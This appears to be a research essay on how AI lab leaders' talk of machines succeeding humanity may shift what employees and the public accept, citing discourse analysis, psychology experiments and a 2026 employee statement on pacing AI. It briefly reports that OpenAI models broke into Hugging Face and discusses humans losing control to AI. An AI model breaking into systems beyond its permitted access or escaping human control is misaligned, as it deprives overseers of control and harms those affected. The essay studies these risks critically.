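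Faith in technology also differs from succession talk. A promise that AI will cure cancer raises a text's adherence score, though it does not involve replacing people. Musk's 2014 hope that humans are not just a boot loader would, if anything, count as admitting a risk and lower the score. Altman's "The Merge" is not among the 14 texts studied. The minimum length rules out social media posts, and Pérez-Urbina left out spoken remarks unless they were published as a blog post or opinion article. Demis Hassabis and Musk, the lab leader who has talked most about succession, had no eligible texts. Pérez-Urbina does not claim that any of this wording affects its audience, and he calls for surveys and experiments to find out.

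Pérez-Urbina overreaches in his close reading of Altman's 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age". Altman wrote that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Pérez-Urbina notices the cautious "can", but argues that phrasing the sentence as a statement makes the good outcome seem inevitable or highly likely. But nearly every sentence in an essay is a statement. If "can" and "will" both count as signs of certainty, no wording could count against his interpretation, so it is better to take hedges at face value.

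### Who acts, and what is certain?

An analyst can ask who acts in a sentence about machine succession, what the speaker presents as certain, and what the imagery leaves out. In *The Merge*, Altman wrote, "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants."

Altman's "we" means all of humanity, although only a few companies design frontier AI and most people had no say. "Will" makes the sentence a flat prediction, and he starts hedging only in the next sentence, with "My guess is".

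"Descendants" is the most persuasive word. Someone who replies that we won't be the first to design our descendants disputes who came first but still accepts that we are designing our descendants. Linguists call an assumption that survives this kind of denial a presupposition. The word also evokes feelings about family, since children normally outlive their parents and decent parents are glad of it. It leaves out that companies will sell these machines, and that parents don't usually lose their vote when their children grow up.

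Still, the word "design" in the sentence is a good reason to resist the image, because evolution doesn't design anything, and people who do can change the design or stop. Altman may also have meant "descendants" more literally than his critics assume, since he predicts in the same post that genetic enhancement will happen, and a genetically altered child would be an actual descendant.

Just before this, Altman explains why he favours a merger. If "two different species" want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species, he writes, "they are going to have conflict". This time the species are the ones acting, and the companies are not mentioned. The "if" does hedge the claim, but Altman immediately treats the condition as met, so conflict seems to follow by a law of nature.

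This evolutionary comparison ignores where aims come from. Animals compete because their ancestors that competed left more offspring. An AI system gets any aims it has from training, which people carry out, however imperfectly. It might well end up wanting power, and OpenAI's chief scientist expects some AI agents to pursue objectives of their own. But that would result from how a company had trained it, and would be a reason to train it differently or not to build it.

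Within a few lines, Altman describes AI both as a rival species and as our offspring. People normally fight a rival but make way for a child, which suggests that he hadn't worked out a single theory of what AI is. Neither image treats AI as a product that its makers could withdraw.

In April 2025, Musk posted that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". Nobody acts in this sentence. Humanity is only described, and "it" refers to nobody in particular, though Musk was then running a company that was trying to build superintelligence. "Appears" is a hedge, while "increasingly" suggests mounting evidence without saying what the evidence is. The image leaves out everything people live for besides building AI. It also leaves out the programmer, since somebody has to write the program that a bootloader starts.

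The boot loader image makes succession sound settled only with certain wording. Musk's 2014 message, which Arena Magazine reprints, begins "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader". This expresses a hope, and "just" leaves open that humans might be more than a boot loader. Musk later removed the hope and added "increasingly", which made his fear sound more like a report of something no one controls.

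A warning can be as selective as an endorsement. *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) takes its title from another of Musk's 2014 remarks. Musk presents the summoning as already under way, but it is a deliberate act that people can stop, so he leaves more room for choice than Altman does with "descendants". He leaves out the possibility that AI might be good. Demons are evil by nature, whereas the labs and their critics disagree about whether people can shape an AI's values. His "we" is also as vague as Altman's, and doesn't identify who would have to stop.

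### The trouble with looking for what is missing

Any short sentence leaves out nearly everything, so an analyst who looks for omissions will always find some. *Whorf's Children* (Stubbs, 1997) quotes an old joke by the sociologists Wes Sharrock and Digby Anderson that critical linguists look for something in the wrong place, complain that they can't find it, and then suggest that someone is hiding it.

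Critical analysts have long been suspicious of wording that leaves out who acts, such as the passive voice ("mistakes were made") and nouns made from verbs. "Handover", for example, doesn't specify who hands over what to whom. But Billig (2008) points out in *The language of critical discourse analysis* that analysts write this way themselves, even while discussing the problem. "Disempowerment", a favourite word of people who fear AI, also omits whoever takes the power. Stubbs lists innocent reasons for leaving the actor out of a passive sentence: the actor may be irrelevant, obvious or already mentioned, or the writer may only want a shorter sentence.

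Comparison shows what a speaker could have written instead. The Nation (2026) quotes a newer statement in which Altman says "We want to build tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". In this version a company acts and has intentions, and it builds tools, which an owner can put down. The Nation's writer compares this with the sentences from 2017 and thinks Altman was trying to calm people frightened by layoffs.

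The reassuring description also leaves something out, since a tool that can do an entire job may replace a worker whatever its maker calls it. But the contrast shows that Altman chose the word "descendants," because he used ordinary words for the same technology when he wanted to reassure people.

### Rival ways of describing AI

Calling AI a "tool" or a "descendant" is an example of framing, which means describing the same thing in words that emphasise some features and leave out others. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied which frames people use for AI and what they argue about. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, using software that groups words by the contexts they appear in. They also held 57 interviews with 44 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people interviewed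 both times.

They found three main disputes. One is about method: whether experts should build their rules into AI or let it develop abilities by learning from enormous amounts of data. Another is about mind, and whether AI is a tool or something closer to a coworker. The last is about morality, especially whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

Succession talk implies a position in each of the three debates, though none of them is about whether AI should succeed humanity. Calling AI a species is easier if it seems to have grown than if engineers wrote its rules, and calling it a child is easier if it seems to have a mind. If its arrival is certain, there is less point in arguing about speed.

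The interviewees described AI in different ways. One called a chatbot an "early proto-entity". Another thought that "coworker" was more of a marketing ploy and that AI was still a tool. A researcher at a leading lab described a model as a cacophony of millions of personalities, probably with no overarching goal. He presumably knew the technology well, and his description is hard to reconcile with Altman's picture of two species competing for dominance.

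A few of them came close to succession talk. One said in 2021 that the most ethical thing people could do would be to "perpetuate fully sapient and sentient intelligence", though he didn't say that humans should make way for it. Another expected people to keep building larger systems "whether that's good or bad", and added, "It's not for me to judge". Declining to judge the outcome he predicted is roughly how someone would talk if it had come to seem settled. But this is one person's remark, and nothing in it shows that he got the idea from a lab leader.

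One of the word groups on Twitter was about existential risk, and the five terms nearest its centre were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". People apparently used words for paradise and annihilation in similar contexts. This fits Musk's use of one metaphor first for a fear and later, as IBTimes UK reported, for a kind of success.

Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a warning can backfire. Someone says that superintelligence is coming, so governments need to regulate the industry strictly. As the message spreads, people drop the call for regulation, and investors and entrepreneurs hear only that superintelligence is coming. Their example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has spent much of his career warning that AI could kill everyone. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

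Altman may have been teasing an opponent, and one anecdote can't show how often warnings get shortened like this. But it is plausible that they do, and that would make lab leaders' many warnings less reassuring than they look, since a shortened warning becomes a prediction. Other listeners ignore warnings altogether. One interviewee said that when he hears "catastrophic" or any other big-sounding word, "I switch off completely".

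The interviewees came from the attendance lists of LinkedIn events, all spoke English, and were probably more senior than most people in the field, so they don't represent the staff of frontier labs. Anthis and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effects of any frame, but they argue that frames are easier to change while people still disagree about them. If so, both a famous speaker who calls AI a species and anyone who objects have more influence now than they will once people settle on a word.

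### What do readers take from it?

Critics of discourse analysis object that the features of a text don't show what its readers take from it, and this objection applies to everything above. Breeze (2011), in *Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics*, reviewed twenty years of such criticism and concluded that the field "lacks a cogent theory of audience effects and audience response". She also says analysts contradict themselves by claiming that ideological meanings lie so deep in a text that only an expert can uncover them, while assuming that ordinary readers absorb them without effort.

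Stubbs objects that the reasoning is circular. If an analyst infers from a text that people think of AI as their child, and then cites the same text to show that language made them think so, she has no evidence of what anyone thinks. She would need separate evidence of people's beliefs or behavior. Stubbs adds that the field has no account of how repetition changes minds. This is a problem for Pérez-Urbina, who believes that repeating a pattern makes it pass for common sense.

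Some gaps are easier to fill. Stubbs examined more than 40,000 uses of "care" and found that "caring" had appeared as an adjective before a noun, as in "a caring society", only since the 1960s. Researchers could trace "species" and "descendants" in writing about AI the same way to learn when the language spread and who used it first, though not whether anyone believed it.

In his post, Altman guesses that humans who don't merge with machines will "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". The word "fade" makes this sound like something that happens without anyone causing it, and he doesn't offer a future in which people decline to build the machines. Readers could take the "branch" to be a dead end or a line that survives off to one side, like the bonobos he has just mentioned.

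Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* cites this passage as proof that even Altman's good outcome means "the complete disappearance of humanity". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* cites it while arguing that a fusion of people and machines may be the next stage of human evolution, and one of the few ways for humans to keep control of the world. Since both writers were responding to the same sentence, their opposite readings must have come largely from what each already believed.

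## How can a leader's words change what others accept?

A leader can change what people tolerate without convincing anyone that AI replacing humanity would be good. Listeners may decide that more people share the leader's view than they had thought, that the outcome is already settled, or that their own side now favours it. People who object may also leave, which makes the group look more accepting. Psychologists and political scientists have studied all these effects, but mostly in research on elections, bans and prejudice.

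### Learning what other people think

People follow what they believe the norms are, and they are often wrong. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin note in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020) that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Someone who privately disliked segregation might have kept quiet for fear of a majority that was smaller than they thought.

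In *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, a 2016 review, the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck say that people learn norms from individuals, from summaries of what a group thinks, and from institutions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* gives an example of each: a friend saying he approves of same-sex marriage, a study reporting that 62% of Americans support it, and the Supreme Court ruling in its favour. A chief executive is an individual whom staff watch closely and also speaks for the institution that employs them, so a single remark can influence what they see as the norm in both ways.

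For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the court's June 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought that others supported same-sex marriage more than before, but their own opinions hadn't changed. The researchers found the same pattern in a separate set of data. In an earlier experiment, they had told participants that a favourable ruling was likely, and this shifted participants' own attitudes as well as their view of what others thought. Personal attitudes didn't shift around the real ruling, which is a reason for caution about short experiments on this subject.

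Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* suggests that people who relied on the court to learn what their neighbours think may have seen it as a knowledgeable institution that understood where opinion was heading. Employees might see a chief executive who talks to every team in the same way, but few members of the public would see a technology boss that way.

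An institution's decision can also backfire if too few people support it beforehand. The psychologist Eric Hehman found that in the 15 states that hadn't legalised same-sex marriage themselves, anti-gay bias rose after the ruling, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S*. He suggests that support in those states was still too low for most people to accept the decision.

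The best experiment on how perceived norms change behaviour comes from Pittsburgh. Hillary Clinton won Pittsburgh's county in 2016 but Donald Trump won the wider metropolitan area, so Bursztyn and colleagues could truthfully tell people that either candidate had won locally. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the area and told half about Trump's victory and half about Clinton's. They then offered everyone a small cash bonus for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration group whose founder wanted a clear "European-American majority". They promised half the participants anonymity and gave the others reason to think that a website would show their names and decisions to other participants from the area.

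Among people who had read that Clinton won, 30% authorised the donation in private, but only 20% did so when they expected others to find out. Among people who had read that Trump won, the figures were 31% and 33%. The news about Trump made almost no difference in private, so it doesn't seem to have made anyone more hostile to immigrants, but it removed the reluctance to donate when others would find out.

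The change in beliefs behind this was fairly small. People who had read about Clinton's victory guessed that 42.6% of Pittsburgh voters would agree with the founder's view, while those who had read about Trump's guessed 50.1%. But the researchers asked for these guesses after the donation decision, and they acknowledge that donors may have raised their estimates to match what they had just done.

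Bursztyn and colleagues also studied the people who judge such behaviour. They gave 1,830 Democrats $2 each to split with a stranger who had made the donation. The Democrats gave an average of 78 cents to someone who had donated privately, whichever candidate had won in his area, 81 cents to someone who had donated publicly where Clinton won, and 88 cents to someone who had donated publicly where Trump won. In that last group, 8% of the Democrats gave nothing, compared with about a fifth in the other three. The researchers think this is because a public donor in an area Trump won might only have been trying to fit in, so the donation reveals less about what he believes.

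Two other experiments by the same researchers support the donation result. An earlier one compared the weeks before and after the 2016 election, and another directly changed people's beliefs about how common anti-Muslim views were.

Inside a lab, all this predicts that a leader's endorsement would make employees who already favour AI succession more willing to say so, and their colleagues slower to shun them. Answers to anonymous surveys would not change. The size of the effect depends on how many employees already hold that view. Nearly a third of the Pittsburgh participants were willing to donate in private, but if only one engineer in a hundred privately thinks that AI should replace us, a chief executive who lifts the taboo will reveal very little support.

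A remark also carries less information than an election, because it reveals only one of the many private opinions that an election would count. Employees mainly learn from it what the boss approves of (an injunctive norm), which matters to them because the boss has a say in promotions. The public has no such reason to care, and is more likely to revise its sense of the norm when a journalist reports that many people in Silicon Valley hold a view, the kind of summary that Tankard and Paluck describe.

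Critics can spread that kind of summary too. In an experiment at Arizona's Petrified Forest, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues found that visitors stole more wood where signs deplored how many people took it than where signs just asked them not to. So a critic who says that half the industry wants to hand the world to machines may make others more willing to accept the idea. Alexandr Wang's statement that "we should not be okay" with a handover is safer, because it expresses disapproval without exaggerating how many people support one.

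### Making the best of what is coming

Several lab leaders have made inevitability claims, or statements that an outcome will happen whatever anyone chooses. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, wrote that the question isn't whether superintelligence will exist. Such a claim could make people more accepting because they often adjust their wishes to their expectations. Psychologists use the term "sweet lemon" for finding merit in something unwelcome that one expects to get. The opposite adjustment appears in Aesop's fable, where the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

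Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, looked for both adjustments in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. They approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, at a shopping mall and on Stanford's campus. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly made by experts with an excellent record, which ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them on a nine-point scale.

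Republicans rated each candidate, Bush or Gore, higher the likelier he seemed to win. Democrats did the same for Gore, but their ratings of Bush rose only modestly, and the rise was only marginally significant. People in neither party showed no clear shift, which fits the researchers' prediction that people rationalise only outcomes they care about.

A forecast of votes also tells people how popular each candidate is, so perceived norms could explain part of this. Kay and colleagues avoided that problem in their second study by telling 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The students minded a very large increase less when it seemed more likely, and found a very large cut less attractive when it seemed less likely. The likelihood of a small change made no difference. Even so, the students always preferred a cut to an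 increase, and those who expected higher fees still didn't want them.

In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found that expecting something can have the opposite effect. They gave 76 undergraduates an expert recommendation for lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely introduce the limits, and others read that it would do so if most officials voted for them, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the recommendation, those told the change was certain were more favourable to it, and those told it was probable were more hostile. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects.

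The researchers then tested how 258 Americans reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. People said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when the ban was certain, but more when it had a small chance of failing. Neither effect appeared when the ban was for India.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, because an 80% chance of higher fees made the Stanford students less opposed to them, while a very likely ban made drivers resist it. Laurin and colleagues say that most earlier research concerned outcomes that had already happened or definitely would, but neither the fee increase nor the election result was certain. Perhaps people reacted differently because a ban takes away something they are free to do. If so, losing control of the future is more like the ban than the fees. The speed-limit study also had only about 25 people in each group, so chance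 may explain some of the difference between the results.

Kristin Laurin, who led that research, next studied real changes as they took effect, in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). San Franciscans surveyed after their city banned the sale of plastic water bottles thought the ban less inconvenient than those surveyed the day before it began. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* also describes her survey of 248 Canadian smokers. After a ban on smoking in certain places took effect, they remembered smoking less in those places than they had originally reported.

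Laurin also surveyed 621 Americans before and after Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Their attitudes towards him became more positive within a week of his taking office, whether or not they said they had learned anything new about him. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of those who had wanted another president or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. Laurin thinks attitudes change when people sense that something is now real. A forecast about the 2030s doesn't create that sense, however confident the speaker is.

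People can also refuse to adjust to a decision they dislike, but they will make the best of it if they consent to how it was made. In *Bounded Rationalization*, Kurt Munz, Adam Eric Greenberg and Vicki Morwitz argue from seven experiments with 2,557 participants that people rationalise an outcome once it feels "resolved and settled". They call this acceptance, though it doesn't involve liking or approving of the outcome. In one experiment, which Costa describes in *When Acceptance Kicks In, We Start Liking What We Get*, people who learned that their employer had booked them a particular hotel cared less about its bad points than they had two weeks earlier. But when the researchers promised participants a choice of free gift and then didn't let them choose, the participants showed no rationalisation.

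Something similar may explain why Republicans didn't resign themselves to losing the 2020 presidential election. *When election expectations fail* reports that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in the vote count widened as people learned the result. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven, quoted by the University of Colorado, said that Republicans grew less confident as evidence mounted that Joe Biden had won. He and his colleagues explain this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Kay and colleagues used the same theory, among others, to predict that losers would warm to the winner, so it isn't much help in predicting which reaction will occur.

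Another problem for the theory comes from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who feel they chose to write it should change their minds more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, and found that having a choice made no significant difference. The original study it was based on had only 30 participants. The new result doesn't refute the findings about elections and bans, which involve no essays, but it weakens the theory behind them. Laurin's field studies support the general idea, but she often works with Kay, and no independent team seems to have directly repeated her studies or his from 2002.

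Vaidis and colleagues found that people who wrote against their own opinion had different attitudes afterwards from people who wrote about something neutral. This could matter inside a lab, where someone has to draft the chief executive's essays and answer questions about them. A sceptical employee who spends a month arguing that machine successors are nothing to fear may find the argument more convincing by the end.

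For most other employees, the prediction depends on whether succession feels settled. It ought to feel less settled to them than to anyone else, because they could refuse to build the technology. But an engineer who thinks a rival company will build it anyway may feel she has no say, and she has agreed to work in a hierarchy where other people make the big decisions. With a lot at stake, she also has more reason to rationalise than someone who rarely thinks about AI.

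When a leader claims that machine succession is inevitable, people may still think it is likely but not certain, because other lab leaders say it can be prevented. Laurin and colleagues found resistance when an outcome seemed likely but not certain. The public also never agreed to let AI companies decide humanity's future, and people who thought that process illegitimate would have even less reason to accept the outcome.

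### Following someone you already trust

Nobody has time to work out a position on every issue, so people often adopt the position of someone they trust. Learning what Trump thinks can change what his supporters say they believe. In Pittsburgh, however, learning that Trump was popular locally didn't change what people did in private.

In "Does Party Trump Ideology?" (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope made use of Trump's habit of supporting both sides of an issue at different times. They told some Republicans that he backed the conservative position on a policy and others that he backed the liberal one, and many followed him in either direction. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, surprisingly, people who called themselves conservatives were the most likely to follow. Some who followed him may only have been showing loyalty in a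 survey, where their answers had no consequences.

Stephen Nicholson had found a different pattern in experiments around the 2008 election, published as "Polarizing Cues" (2012). Endorsements from John McCain and Barack Obama didn't persuade their own parties' supporters but pushed the other party's supporters away. The results may differ because Trump's supporters are unusually devoted, or because people had weaker opinions on the policies Barber and Pope chose. Either way, supporters don't reliably follow their leader, and a disliked speaker can lose a cause more support than they win for it.

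The speaker's standing also affects what people take to be normal. Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt (2025), in *How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms*, compared similar statements by mainstream-right and radical-right politicians. The mainstream politicians' statements weakened right-wing people's perception of the norm against such views. The radical politicians' statements provoked a backlash among left-wing people, who are more attached to the norm, but the mainstream politicians' statements did not. Valentim and colleagues think the two kinds of politician had different effects because mainstream politicians represent more people or have higher status.

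If the same is true of AI, a respected chief executive's mild endorsement of machine succession would do more to normalise the idea than an enthusiastic one from someone most people consider a crank. The comparison with political parties is loose, because voters know roughly where each party stands and whether they support it, while many people have no opinion about the head of an AI company.

Elon Musk is an exception because he has both devoted admirers and people who can't stand him. His remark that being a boot loader might count as success could persuade some of his admirers and make his critics more opposed to the idea. A poll that reported only the national average might show no change. Researchers would need to know what each person thought of Musk before hearing the remark.

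Employees of a lab chose to work for its leader, so they probably trust that person more than outsiders do. But the people who followed a leader most faithfully in Barber and Pope's study included those who knew little about the subject, whereas lab employees know a great deal about AI. They have also seen which of the leader's earlier predictions came true. I expect them to defer less on technical questions than on whether succession would be good, where an engineer has no special expertise.

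People who trust a leader are just as likely to believe the leader's warnings. Employees who admire Jakub Pachocki have heard him say that the future should stay in humanity's hands. If they believe him, they will probably become less willing to accept succession.

### Changing who works there

A lab can become more accepting of succession even if its leader never changes anyone's mind. In "The People Make the Place" (1987), the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes mainly from who is in it. A founder's goals attract people who share them, the organisation hires the applicants who seem to fit, and people who turn out not to fit tend to leave, so the staff grow more alike over time. Schneider thought this could be dangerous, because an organisation of similar people may be slow to notice that it needs to change.

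In 1998 he and three colleagues tested the idea with personality data on about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. They found that managers within an organisation tended to have similar personalities, and other researchers have since found similar clustering. Adults' personalities change slowly, so employers alone probably did not cause the resemblance. But an employer could influence a person's opinion about machine successors more easily than her personality.

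Here is an example with invented numbers. A lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 accept AI succeeding humanity, and its chief executive starts giving speeches in favour of succession. Over the next year, 10% of the employees who accept succession leave, and so do 20% of the others. The lab hires 180 replacements. Because the speeches have also affected who applies, 30% of the new employees accept succession.

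| | At the start | Leave | Join | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept succession | 200 | 20 | 54 | 234 |
| Don't accept it | 800 | 160 | 126 | 766 |
| All employees | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 1,000 |

The share of staff who accept succession rises from 20% to 23.4%, though nobody has changed their mind. Departures and hiring contribute about equally to the rise. If 20% of the replacements had accepted succession, the same share as among the original staff, departures alone would have raised the figure to 21.6%.

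The 3.4-point increase would build up if the same rates continued. About 33% of employees would accept succession after five years, and the share would eventually level off at about 46%. That is well above the 30% among recruits because people who accept succession stay longer. Acceptance rises faster in a fast-growing company. If this lab had doubled to 2,000 people in the first year by hiring 1,180 on the same terms, acceptance would have reached 26.7% by the end of that year.

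The chief executive would not have caused any of this if people left for other reasons. Employees quit because of money, children and bad managers, and those who dislike the idea of machine successors may differ from their colleagues in age or type of work, which could also affect how often they quit. Researchers would have to follow the same employees for several years and check whether objectors began leaving at a higher rate after the speeches. They would also have to compare people who applied before the speeches with those who applied after.

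Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A leader who warns about losing control may attract people who want to prevent it and put off those who think the worry is silly. Since most lab leaders have given such warnings, selection could have made some labs less accepting of succession.

Selection can also affect norms. Once most objectors have left, the remaining employees hear fewer objections and conclude that fewer of their colleagues object. They are right, unlike the white Americans of 1968, but this belief could still lead the last few objectors to keep quiet.

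Members of the public can stop listening to a leader, just as employees can resign. People who are tired of Musk's posts unfollow him, and those who still read the posts seem to have been persuaded even if they always agreed with him. A survey of a leader's followers or podcast audience would therefore overestimate his influence.

### An outcome nobody has experienced

Bursztyn and colleagues are cautious about applying their results even to ordinary elections, and applying them to AI succession is a much bigger leap. Their results probably apply best inside a lab. In Pittsburgh, some people privately held a stigmatised view and worried about what others nearby would think of them. Sigal Samuel found much the same at the gathering of successionists, where people from frontier labs didn't want her to name them. Only evidence from staff can show whether enough of their colleagues share the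 view for a change in the norm to matter.

The research on rationalisation is harder to apply. Kay and colleagues found it only among people with something at stake, and someone who thinks of machine successors as science fiction has no discomfort to relieve. Laurin and colleagues also warn that people may be unable to rationalise something too sudden or abhorrent, even if it is certain, such as a government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages from now on. Human extinction surely belongs in that category, but a comfortable life under friendly machines, like the one in the Culture novels that Musk admires, might not.

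Timing is another difference. Trump's presidency and the bottle ban each began on a particular day, and attitudes changed around that day. Humans might lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, with no single day on which the loss became real, but each small step would have its own start date. A company would let an AI system approve its loans, a ministry would let one draft its budget, and once each arrangement was in place, the people affected would find reasons to think it was fine. Hans Moravec expected people to get used to his future similarly. If he was right, the products AI companies sell could do more to make people accept losing control than anything their leaders say about successors.

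## What do people who work at AI companies believe?

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help the world build a way of slowing AI down. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", records the views of far more lab employees than any survey described below, but it is about controlling AI and never mentions AI succeeding humanity.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints the full text. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then race "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society may need to buy time, but every company and country feels pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories want the government to support an international effort to develop those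 tools. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but are worried about how the technology is advancing.

People could sign this statement for very different reasons. thezvi supports it and thinks its drafters made it vague so that more people would join. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or AI replacing humans as the smartest beings on the planet.

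Even Daniel Faggella, who hopes a "worthy successor" will take over from humans, welcomed the statement as a middle way between international tyranny and releasing uncontrollable AI. He doesn't work at a lab, but an employee who shared his hopes could have signed without contradicting himself. So a signature suggests that someone worries about losing control too soon or by accident, but it is much weaker evidence that they want humans to stay in charge permanently.

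### How many signed?

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the public list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 worked elsewhere. Nearly a quarter, 267 people, withheld their names. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI. News reports in September still put it at just over 1,300, so most of the people who were going to sign probably did so in the first week.

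The share of each company's employees who signed is hard to determine. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whose figures thezvi reprints, estimated it by dividing each company's signatures on the first evening by its employee count on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% |

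These figures are rough because LinkedIn's counts depend on what people put in their profiles. The last row also compares signatures from all of Google with DeepMind's headcount alone, so DeepMind's true share must have been lower. Trask left out Meta.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only frontier lab that thezvi found conspicuously missing from the statement. Its founder, Elon Musk, has talked about succession more than any other lab leader. The lab's absence could mean that such talk makes staff more accepting, but it could also mean that hardly anyone at xAI was shown the statement, or that they were afraid for their jobs.

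About 96% of the employees Trask counted had not signed by that evening. Some presumably disagreed, but others probably hadn't seen the statement, disliked petitions on principle or thought this one too weak. So we can't infer from the list what a typical employee believes. It is better evidence about senior staff, since far more than 4% of the biggest names signed, according to thezvi.

### Were staff following their leaders?

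Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI were among those who signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Employees might have been following their leaders, pressing them or simply agreeing with them.

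There is some evidence that Anthropic's staff follow the company's lead. Nolan reports that in June the company argued in published research that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately, and a month later its staff signed a request for those tools. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, began his comment with the company's position that humans should remain in control of AI development, then added, "I strongly agree".

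But many of the Anthropic employees who signed the statement did so anonymously, though their chief executive had signed it openly. An anonymous signature could not have won them favor at work, so they probably believed what they signed. They may have withheld their names to avoid attention from strangers online rather than from their managers.

The statement puts little pressure on the companies, because the signatories addressed it to Washington. Leaders who say they can't slow down alone want much the same thing as the signatories. But a few commenters criticised their employers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation because she thought the risks were too serious to leave to companies' voluntary promises. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic,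 wrote that nobody knows how to keep machines smarter than humans under control, and called building them anyway "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Most signatories seem to have signed because they agreed with the statement. One reason to think so is that leaders and staff had been watching the same events. Shortly before the statement came out, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan reports widespread alarm inside the labs, and Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, gave the incident as a reason for signing. David Krueger, the professor who had testified to Canadian MPs in February, guessed that many signatories felt "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to". Selection matters too, since people who already worry about AI may choose to work at Anthropic.

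Some signatories wanted to change what their colleagues thought others believed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that labs in China and America can coordinate once people at each see that all the others want to slow down too. Both were trying to shift a descriptive norm that succession talk might shift in the opposite direction.

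They had some reason to think that worried colleagues were keeping quiet. Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley, has observed that "doomer" is a low-status label there. An engineer who fears losing control of AI might not tell her colleagues if she expects them to call her a doomer. A list with Amodei's name near the top makes the label harder to apply.

### What signatories wrote about control

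Seventy signatories left public comments. About ten wrote explicitly about human control, disempowerment or the risk of losing control, and many more wrote about competition between companies and the need for time. None of the seventy welcomed the idea of AI replacing humans.

The clearest statements came from engineers. Eider Oliveira of Google wanted humans to be "in control all the way", and Michael Thiessen, also at Google, wanted to work with China to "ensure the future remains human". Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, feared that an arms race with China could end in "the general disempowerment of humanity". At Meta, Michael Tontchev thought people might be able to stay in control of superhuman AI but weren't on track to be ready for it. He compared the alternative to playing chess against a superintelligence, where "you will just lose".

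An anonymous Anthropic employee described a mood that sounds closer to resignation, writing that outsiders don't realise people inside the companies are debating whether AI will be advancing itself "past our control in two years or four". If that is accurate, some lab staff no longer ask whether humans will lose control of AI development, only when. Critical discourse analysts would call this naturalisation. But the writer hadn't come to terms with the prospect, and said that society's lack of preparation "terrifies me".

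Other comments suggest the matter is less settled. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet and wanted the option to slow down in case it became so. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely.

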